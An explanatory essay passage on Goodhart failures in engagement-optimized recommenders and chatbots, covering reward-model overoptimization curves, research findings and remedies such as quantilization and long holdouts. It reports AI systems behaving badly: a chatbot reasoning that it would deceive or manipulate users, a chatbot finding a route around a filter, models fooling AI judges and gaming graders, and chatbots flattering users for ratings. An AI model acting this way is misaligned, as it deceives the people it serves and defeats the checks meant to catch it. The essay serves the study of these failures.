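Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied to users. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it often wrote that it would manipulate or deceive users for their own benefit. This would be evidence of intent if the written reasoning reflected how the chatbot arrived at its replies, but earlier research has found that such text can be misleading, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion. They compare the chatbot's justifications to motivated reasoning, in which people find reasons for what they already wanted to do.

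If the developer doesn't intend the harm, this is a causal Goodhart failure, because the developer wrongly expects approval and benefit to rise together. The GPT-4o update fits this description, and OpenAI's quick rollback suggests that the company made an honest mistake.

But a developer who treats the failure as only causal may expect to fix it by blocking the harmful route. In the booking experiment, the chatbot developed another one. It didn't need to know about the filter, because each round of training favoured replies that got past it and still won approval. As long as training continues on the same signal, the developer should expect new tactics, much as Facebook had to expect them from publishers. If training stops, the chatbot no longer adapts in this way, but a company that keeps choosing new versions by how often users return may still select for the same behaviour.

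The people who choose the training signal have intentions, which can change as they learn more. Before April 2025, OpenAI's leaders could say they hadn't foreseen how much thumbs-up ratings would favour flattery, although some staff had warned against relying too heavily on user signals. By December they knew about this effect, and Altman asked for more use of those signals because he believed the company had made them safe.

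## Which failures get worse as systems are optimized harder?

All four failures can get worse as a company optimizes a metric harder, but at different rates. Losses from ordinary noise grow slowly, while losses from extreme values can stay small through much of the optimization and then exceed the gains. Most of the measurements come from language models optimized against a reward model, because researchers can increase the optimization in steps and check the results with a more accurate evaluation.

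### Measuring optimization pressure

The simplest measure of pressure is the number of candidates compared. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 draft replies applies more pressure than choosing from ten. This measure doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which changes the model gradually instead of choosing among drafts. Researchers therefore also measure how far a model's replies have moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

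KL = average of log [P_new(reply) / P_old(reply)].

P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to a reply, and the average covers replies from the new model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical models are 0 nats apart. For best-of-n selection, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. Comparing a hundred times as many drafts therefore moves the replies only about four times as far.

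The derivation of the formula ranks all possible replies by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n drafts lands at rank u with density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning drafts gives the formula. This assumes that drafts never repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a chatbot has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the distance can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes.

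### The first systematic curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as optimization pressure rises. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models (the proxy) and scored the language model's replies with the large one.

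The proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the large model's score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the gain from optimizing and β how quickly it is lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The other curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

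Larger reward models and more training data led to better results. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization pressure in both methods.

Gao and colleagues also relate the curves to the four kinds of Goodhart failure. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, with a steeper slope than α, and they interpret the difference as regressional failure. They attribute most of β to extremal failure, because optimization produces replies unlike those the reward model learned from. Causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their data. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection will then produce longer answers that are no better. They expect no adversarial failure, because their models aren't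 capable enough to manipulate the reward model, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models that are.

The table applies this interpretation to invented values: a proxy score of 1.2d, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts compared | KL (nats) | Proxy score | Regressional loss | Extremal loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
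| 150 | 4.02 | 2.41 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.92 | 0.49 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.80 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

As the number of drafts increases from 4 to 60,000, the regressional loss grows fourfold and the extremal loss about sixteenfold. The draft chosen from 60,000 is hardly better than the one chosen from 4, although its proxy score is four times as high.

Splitting a fitted curve this way doesn't prove what caused each part, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports the extremal explanation. As the number of drafts grew, results from ordinary best-of-n selection again rose and then fell, while results from a version that penalized unfamiliar replies kept improving.

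### What research since 2025 has changed

How far a team can safely push depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true reward. Once K exceeds the logarithm on the right, optimizing harder can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization. The largest dataset in the experiments had 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest, which extends the useful range of K by only about 6.2 nats. The best achievable reward grew with data roughly as the theory predicts. But the theory assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, and the experiments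 selected among or reweighted existing replies instead of training a model to write new ones.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The theorem appears to need a further assumption, that average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. If that assumption holds, a team that has watched true reward rise and then fall can't recover it by increasing n further.

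The initial rise isn't guaranteed either. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge that couldn't see the correct answer accepted theirs. In one case, acceptance rose from 68 to 100 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent. With a stronger judge, acceptance rose from 47 to 58 percent while accuracy stayed at 33 percent. Even that judge accepted a neat solution that gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less, but no pairing clearly improved accuracy.

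The evidence is less clear on whether larger language models over-optimize sooner. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and found that true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained models of four sizes to write stories that an AI judge would prefer. When the judge reasoned before answering, quality peaked at about step 130 for the largest model, step 320 for the next, and near the end of the 460-step run for the two smallest. When the judge answered directly, larger models reached higher quality without the same early decline. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study of a different training method in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

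Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test didn't show how well it would work as a training target. The reasoning judges were more accurate, but a larger reference judge rated the stories from training against the direct judges as better in seven of eight comparisons. In one of those seven, 94 percent of the sampled stories began with the same line, a repetition that anyone reading several of them would surely notice. A second AI judge, comparing a small sample of stories, found no clear difference. A team that can accurately predict satisfaction with today's videos should therefore be cautious about using the prediction as a target.

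### A reward score is not user benefit

The "true" reward in most of these experiments is another model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. User benefit could therefore start to fall while the "true" reward is still rising.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a suspicion without evidence or scripting a break-up message. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. User ratings can therefore reflect harm only if the user notices it.

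The researchers then tested whether stronger optimization made this distortion worse. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite it, they chose the best of up to 32 replies according to a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection didn't reduce the share of problematic replies, though it didn't increase it much either, so a higher score didn't mean that users were safer from the problem.

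### The four failures under pressure

Demski and Garrabrant expect the four failures to appear roughly in the order shown below as optimization gets stronger.

| Failure | How the loss changes with pressure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Grows slowly and stays mild if errors are light-tailed and independent of benefit | Theorem |
| Causal | Grows with the number of levers that move the metric alone | Inference |
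| Extremal | Appears past a turning point, then can outweigh the gains | Measured for reward models; inference for engagement |
| Adversarial | Grows with the stakes and the exploiter's skill | Exploitation measured in simulations; growth with stakes is inference |

Regressional loss is the least worrying failure as optimization gets harder. In the earlier example with two bell curves, going from 10 to 10,000 items multiplied both the shortfall and the benefit by 2.5. Heavy-tailed errors can remove that gain in benefit, though *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the worst collapse for some heavy-tailed rewards.

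Causal loss depends on which changes a system can make. Suppose a team measures minutes perfectly and launches whichever change adds the most. One change works by improving the videos, while *k* others, such as autoplay, add minutes without adding benefit. If each is equally likely to add the most minutes, the team launches the helpful change with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one in two when *k* is 1 and one in ten when *k* is 9. These odds don't get worse if the team finds helpful changes as quickly as unhelpful ones. But a better way to teach cooking is probably harder to find than another moment to send a notification, so the odds are likely to get worse as the team keeps searching.

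More automated optimization usually adds ways to influence users. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes that designers who add a language model to a recommender can also influence users through the model's instructions and examples. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that causal mistakes tend to appear only once an AI system is fully deployed, because in limited tests people choose the possible actions and already understand most of their effects.

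Extremal loss can arrive with little warning, because the metric may work well until the turning point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a severe version of this loss for very capable AI. Under their conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal defined by outcomes will eventually do far worse than one acting at random, though an agent of limited ability can produce valuable results with the same goal. The theorem concerns agents that can reshape their surroundings, so it doesn't predict when a video app will start to harm people. But it shows how a goal that worked for a weak system can become dangerous in a stronger one.

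Adversarial loss grows as cheating becomes more profitable or easier. Suppose the cost of gaming a feed is spread evenly among creators from $0 to $100. If the top position is worth $10, a tenth of creators would profit from gaming the feed. If it is worth $50, half would, and if an AI tool then halves everyone's costs, all of them would. Honest creators may still refuse, but they will lose places to those who cheat.

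People already know how to exploit AI systems. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 ways for sellers to rewrite web pages so that an AI shopping adviser would recommend flawed products. Across 600 cases, the rewriting increased how often the adviser included the flawed product in its recommendations by up to 83.2 percentage points, though an effect that large was not typical. The study didn't vary how much money was at stake.

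Models can also become skilled at exploiting metrics. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible cheating appeared only in models that could also predict what the automated grader would accept, and both abilities emerged above a certain size. The paper tested only one environment, but Gao and colleagues' reason for leaving out adversarial failure no longer applies to models in general.

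### Recommenders and chatbots

A recommender can optimize very hard. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the top video out of a million amounts to 12.8 nats of optimization, more than the strongest best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues tried. But better ranking alone can't keep Ines up until three in the morning if no video in the catalogue would.

A chatbot isn't limited to choosing from a catalogue, and small changes to each word of a reply add up. If training shifts each word of a 100-word reply by an average of 0.2 nats of KL divergence, the whole reply shifts by 20 nats. Best-of-n selection would need about 1.3 billion drafts to shift it that far. KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods, so this is only a rough guide to how much further a chatbot can be optimized than a system that picks from a catalogue.

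Chatbots are also more exposed than video recommenders to both regressional and extremal failure. A popular video's score can come from a million viewings, which average out most random errors. Nobody has seen a chatbot's new reply before, so the system has to predict its score, and the prediction is least reliable for unusual replies.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations adds to the causal and adversarial risks. A feed can learn that Ines watches sad videos after midnight, but a chatbot may also have a record that she has quarrelled with her sister and hates being left alone. In the simulated experiments described earlier, a short description of the user was enough for a chatbot to treat easily influenced users differently. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more information about its user. The added risk from memory is an inference, because no experiment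 seems to have compared feeds and chatbots under equal optimization pressure.

The same abilities can help people. Ines can tell a chatbot that she has two eggs, no oven and a nut allergy, and get a recipe that no video covers. She can also ask it to keep its answers short, and she benefits from its flexibility if the company rewards it for following that request. But if the company rewards long conversations, the chatbot has more ways than a feed to prolong them.

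Recommenders can have unintended effects even when they don't write anything. *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix model that assembles a whole homepage. All five versions in an A/B test improved the company's main engagement metric, but also changed the mix of what people saw in ways the team hadn't aimed for. The team says these changes aren't necessarily bad. In a separate offline test, reinforcement learning raised the predicted reward of the pages, but the researchers gave this result little weight because the model had been trained on the same reward.

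Feeds and chatbots are also becoming more alike. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes an industrial system that generates personalized videos and uses clicks and conversions as its core reward. Such a feed no longer depends on what creators have made, so it can vary its output much as a chatbot can.

### Why more pressure may not mean more harm

The risk of losing users can limit these failures. Dissatisfied users leave, as in the models of moreish apps and clickbait, so a company that depends on retention has to keep them at least somewhat satisfied. This protects people best from harms they notice. Irritating notifications drive users away, but someone who has been convinced of a false belief by a chatbot may give it a thumbs-up. Leaving is also harder when a person's friends or playlists are on the service.

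Better models may also estimate benefit more accurately. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight in training to plays linked with returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. That should make the model less likely to recommend a clip that holds people for one evening and puts them off the next day. But returning and exploring are still measures of use rather than benefit.

Research on other tasks suggests that greater ability can narrow the gap without closing it. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on tests they could see and on hidden tests of whether the software worked. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, and stronger agents did better on the hidden ones, but even the strongest had a gap between the two. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all learned to exploit a weak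 grader, though the larger ones also scored higher with a panel of stronger graders. Companies have no test of a chatbot's benefit to its users that is as clear as a hidden test of software.

The way a company earns money matters too. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. A subscriber who sends 300 messages leaves the company $17, while one who sends 3,000 costs it $10 more than they pay. The company then has a reason to answer in fewer messages, as long as people keep subscribing. If the company instead earns 2 cents from an advertisement shown with each message, every extra message adds 1 cent of profit. A subscription can still encourage dependence, because someone who feels unable to manage without a chatbot won't cancel.

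*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models AI answer services that choose between advertising and encouraging subscriptions. It finds that the choice that earns the most also maximizes total welfare, except when the difference in revenue is small. But total welfare includes the company's earnings, so it can rise even when users are worse off. If an advertisement earns the company 10 units more than the alternative and makes the user 3 units worse off, total welfare rises by 7.

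## How can a product team find out which failure it has, and what helps?

Suppose the team behind Ines's video app tests a new version for two weeks, and sessions get 8 percent longer. The gain could come from luck, from a few sessions that run far too long, from a feature that keeps people watching without helping them, or from creators who have started padding their videos. The table lists a check for each possibility, starting with the easiest. The team should run all four even if an early one finds a problem, because real cases often involve more than one type of failure.

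| Question | Data needed | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gain appear in a fresh sample? (noise) | A second test on new users | Errors that repeat, such as minutes from sleeping viewers |
| Does benefit fall in the longest sessions? (extremal) | Session lengths matched with survey answers, including many from long sessions | Differences between people; lengths nobody has reached yet |
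| Does a randomized change in use alter a separate measure of benefit? (causal) | Random assignment and a later survey of everyone, including people who left | Small or late effects; effects on users' friends |
| Have creators or the model changed their behaviour? (adversarial) | Dated copies of the catalogue, or a fixed set of prompts run on every version | Tactics nobody thought to look for; trends with other causes |

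### Working through the checks

Because of the winner's curse, the team should expect a smaller gain the second time. Suppose the first estimate had a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the true effects of past versions varied around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best guess for the true gain is then 4 percent, half of the 8 percent first measured. A second result near 4 percent would fit that guess, while one near zero would suggest that there is little real gain to explain.

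Next, the team should look at which sessions got longer. If the average session lasts 25 minutes, an 8 percent gain adds 2 minutes, which could mean that every session grew by 2 minutes or that 2 percent of them grew by 100. A random survey of 5,000 sessions would include only about 100 from the longest 2 percent, so the team should survey more of those. Lower ratings after the longest sessions would suggest extremal failure but not prove it, because someone who watches until three in the morning may have been unhappy before opening the app.

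To test for causal failure, the team can randomize the suspected feature, such as a shorter countdown, and ask everyone about their sleep a few weeks later. A result of no significant change is reassuring only if the test was large enough. With 1,000 people in each group and the usual settings, the test would often miss a fall in wellbeing smaller than about 0.13 standard deviations. That threshold is twice the effect of leaving Facebook.

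An A/B test can't detect padding that reaches both groups. The team could instead show raters undated recipe videos from before and after the ranking changed and ask how many minutes of each were useful. For a chatbot, the team could save a few hundred prompts, including some in which the user says goodbye, and compare the replies from each new version.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A recommender can also change in response to a test, because it keeps learning from what people do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users.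 The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75 percent, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Only 18 percent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers estimate that total use rose by 13.5 percent among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. In the eighth week after the campaign, night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

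According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Their response to the reminders revealed this preference. The recommender then showed them more games, anime and celebrity entertainment, and fewer videos about books and the news. The researchers consider, but don't favour, another explanation, that the reminders may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content.

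The study describes the result as a better match between users and content. But a better match may also keep someone awake at three in the morning, and the study measured use rather than sleep. If the team had counted only how many people received a reminder, the campaign would have looked like a success. Well-meant features therefore need the same checks as features designed to increase time spent, and the team should keep comparing the groups after it removes the feature.

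### Better measurement and limits on optimization

If the problem is noise, the team can shrink its estimates and average several measures. In the earlier example, where benefit and error both had variance 1, an item's expected benefit was half its score. Averaging four such measures with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, and expected benefit rises to 80 percent of the score. The errors in watch time and the share of videos finished aren't independent, because a sleeping viewer raises both measures. The errors in a survey the next day are much closer to independent of these.

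Extremal failure calls for a limit on how far the system may move from familiar behaviour. One such limit is quantilization, a method by Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced. It is meant for goals that leave out something people care about, as when someone tells an AI system to make money on the stock market and it has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the things it might ordinarily do by their score on the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the highest scorer. No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

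expected harm ≤ expected harm of familiar behaviour / *q*,

where harm is zero or more.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's ordinary replies is seriously harmful, and the harmful ones happen to score highest. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent would give a harmful reply one time in 100. A system that writes 10,000 drafts and takes the best would give one 63 percent of the time. But the quantilizer's replies would score lower on average. If scores follow a bell curve, they would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best of 10,000.

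The guarantee is only as good as the familiar behaviour, so a feed that has been optimised for time spent for ten years is a poor starting point. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a chatbot picks from the top half of its possible replies ten times in a row, a harmful conversation can become up to 1,024 times as likely, so the limit should cover the whole conversation. A video team could apply the same idea more simply by refusing to launch versions that push many sessions past the lengths at which it has measured benefit.

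### Testing benefit directly

The remedy for causal failure is to run experiments that measure user benefit. Outside researchers can sometimes do this without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives that, for example, promoted compassionate posts or added news from credible outlets.

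On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations). Most of that decline came from two alternatives, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Less hostility may be good for society without being pleasant for the user, so before a team sees the results, it has to decide whose benefit it is testing.

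### Making metrics harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests countering adversarial failure by keeping a metric secret, varying it at random, combining several metrics, or choosing the metric after people have acted. It also recommends that, before adopting a metric, a team imagine how people might game it.

Suppose padding a video costs a creator $3 in effort and earns an extra $10 when the platform ranks by minutes. Now suppose the platform instead picks one of five measures at random for each video, and padding helps with only one of them. The expected gain falls to $2, which is less than the $3 cost. But creators may find this confusing or unfair. Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and that people respond less well to complicated metrics. A platform could publish the five measures and keep only the random pick secret.

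A team can also use a signal that is harder to fake. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2020 that comments appealing to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those appealing to one side. A party that provokes only its own supporters would score poorly on such a measure.

### Asking people what they want to see

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues already used models that predict how people would answer surveys about individual items. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them worth their time cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. Survey wording matters because people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread out the responses.

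Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a larger use of surveys. The company asked random viewers of its short videos how well a video matched their interests. According to their answers, only 48.3 percent of the videos that the company's older rules identified as matches were correct. A model trained on the answers raised that share to 63.2 percent. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent.

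That is good evidence that surveys can improve recommendations. But Meta seems to have judged the model by the same kind of survey answer it was trained to predict, so some improvement was to be expected. Ines can also lose an hour of sleep to a video that matches her interests perfectly.

Giving people what they say they want can have side effects too. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues also built each participant a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. These feeds contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's own ranking, but almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other.

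People may therefore have seen more political content they agreed with. The result is tentative, because a real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, the feed was much less hostile and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

### The Georgetown proposals

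In March 2025, a panel of researchers and technologists published Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, which argues that the choice between engagement ranking and a chronological feed is a false one. It asks platforms to do three main things:

- *Disclose how the system works.* Platforms would publish the data and weights in their ranking, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams.
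- *Offer choices and safer defaults.* Users could switch between recommenders, and minors would get one designed for their long-term value. A platform that doesn't know what that is would have to give them a feed without personalization.
- *Run long holdouts.* Platforms would keep some users off new features for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them.

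The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines the goal as what people want when they think ahead, which is close to considered preference. It treats settings that people choose themselves as the best evidence, then the accounts they follow, surveys, and predictions based on such data. Surveys about regret or loss of self-control would show whether the system was failing its users.

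Few people change their settings. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35 percent kept them hidden when the option was on by default. The default may therefore matter more than offering the choice, which supports the panel's proposal for minors.

Most platforms also have no holdout longer than a quarter, though they may run thousands of short tests a year, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. The commentary gives the dating app Hinge as a good example of measuring benefit outside a product. Hinge asks people whether they met and how the date went, so a couple who delete the app can count as a success.

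Chatbot makers could ask similar questions. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, rather than just whether people liked an answer at the time. It had also worked with more than 90 physicians to write scoring guides for long conversations. An outside grader is less likely than the user to be swayed by flattery, but sees only the conversation, not what the user did afterward. The announcement gave no results from either effort.

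### When the survey becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies to surveys and wellbeing scores too. Suppose half of an app's users are satisfied, and 15 percent of the satisfied users answer a survey but only 5 percent of the others do. The survey will then show 75 percent satisfaction. Companies can give more weight to groups that answer less often, as Bakhshi and colleagues did using age, region and past activity. That doesn't help if satisfied people are still more likely to answer than unsatisfied people of the same age, region and activity level.

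A company can also choose its survey questions badly. If it picks the question that best predicts whether users return the next day, as Bakhshi and colleagues did, its ranking uses people's own answers but still optimizes for retention. Some former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

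Chatbots make the problem worse, since they can learn to flatter people into giving better ratings. A team can guard against this by keeping at least one survey out of training and sending it days later to ask whether the advice worked. This survey loses some of its value if the team tests 50 versions of the chatbot and launches whichever scores highest, so the team should change the questions from time to time.

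Broad questions are harder to influence but less sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes, 2 percent fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing didn't change. A team probably needs both narrow questions to detect a feature's effects and broad ones to check that an improvement on one point hasn't come with harm elsewhere.

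Some benefits arrive too late for an early survey or a short holdout to detect. Someone learning Spanish may find the lessons tiring for months before she can talk to her mother-in-law. If surveyed after two weeks, she would rate an easier app higher even though it teaches her less, and the team could correct that mistake only with a long holdout.

These problems are reasons to be cautious about surveys, but most of them also affect minutes watched. Surveys are worth adding because they fail in different ways. A sleeping viewer adds two hours to the log but doesn't answer the survey, so a version that does well on both measures is less likely to have done so by accident.

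### What the alternatives cost in engagement

Changes that keep personalization have cost far less engagement than chronological feeds.

| Change | Measured effect on engagement |
|---|---|
| Mostly chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | Time spent down 20% and 10% over three months |
| Chronological feed, Twitter | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| Quality signals in ranking, Facebook | About 0.4% fewer posts seen after a month; more activity after two years |
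| Lower ranking for tabloid-style videos, YouTube | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks; higher by three months |
| Survey-trained ranking, Facebook's short videos | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| Five alternative rankings, on average | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 |

The increase on X suggests that a platform's usual ranking isn't always the best even for engagement. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing business. But the researchers could change feeds only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Companies are also more likely to publish results like Meta's than results from a survey model that lost them users, so the table may understate the losses from using the alternatives.

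There are no published figures for what a company gives up by using other remedies. Shrinking an estimate loses no real engagement by itself, though it may lead a team to reject a few good versions. Nobody seems to have measured how much engagement a feed would lose by using quantilization or randomly varied metrics. The loss from a holdout is easier to work out. If a feature really adds 8 percent to time spent, keeping 1 percent of users off it for a year reduces the company's total minutes by about 0.08 percent. A small company would have to hold back a larger share of its users to learn anything, which would leave fewer for testing its next idea.
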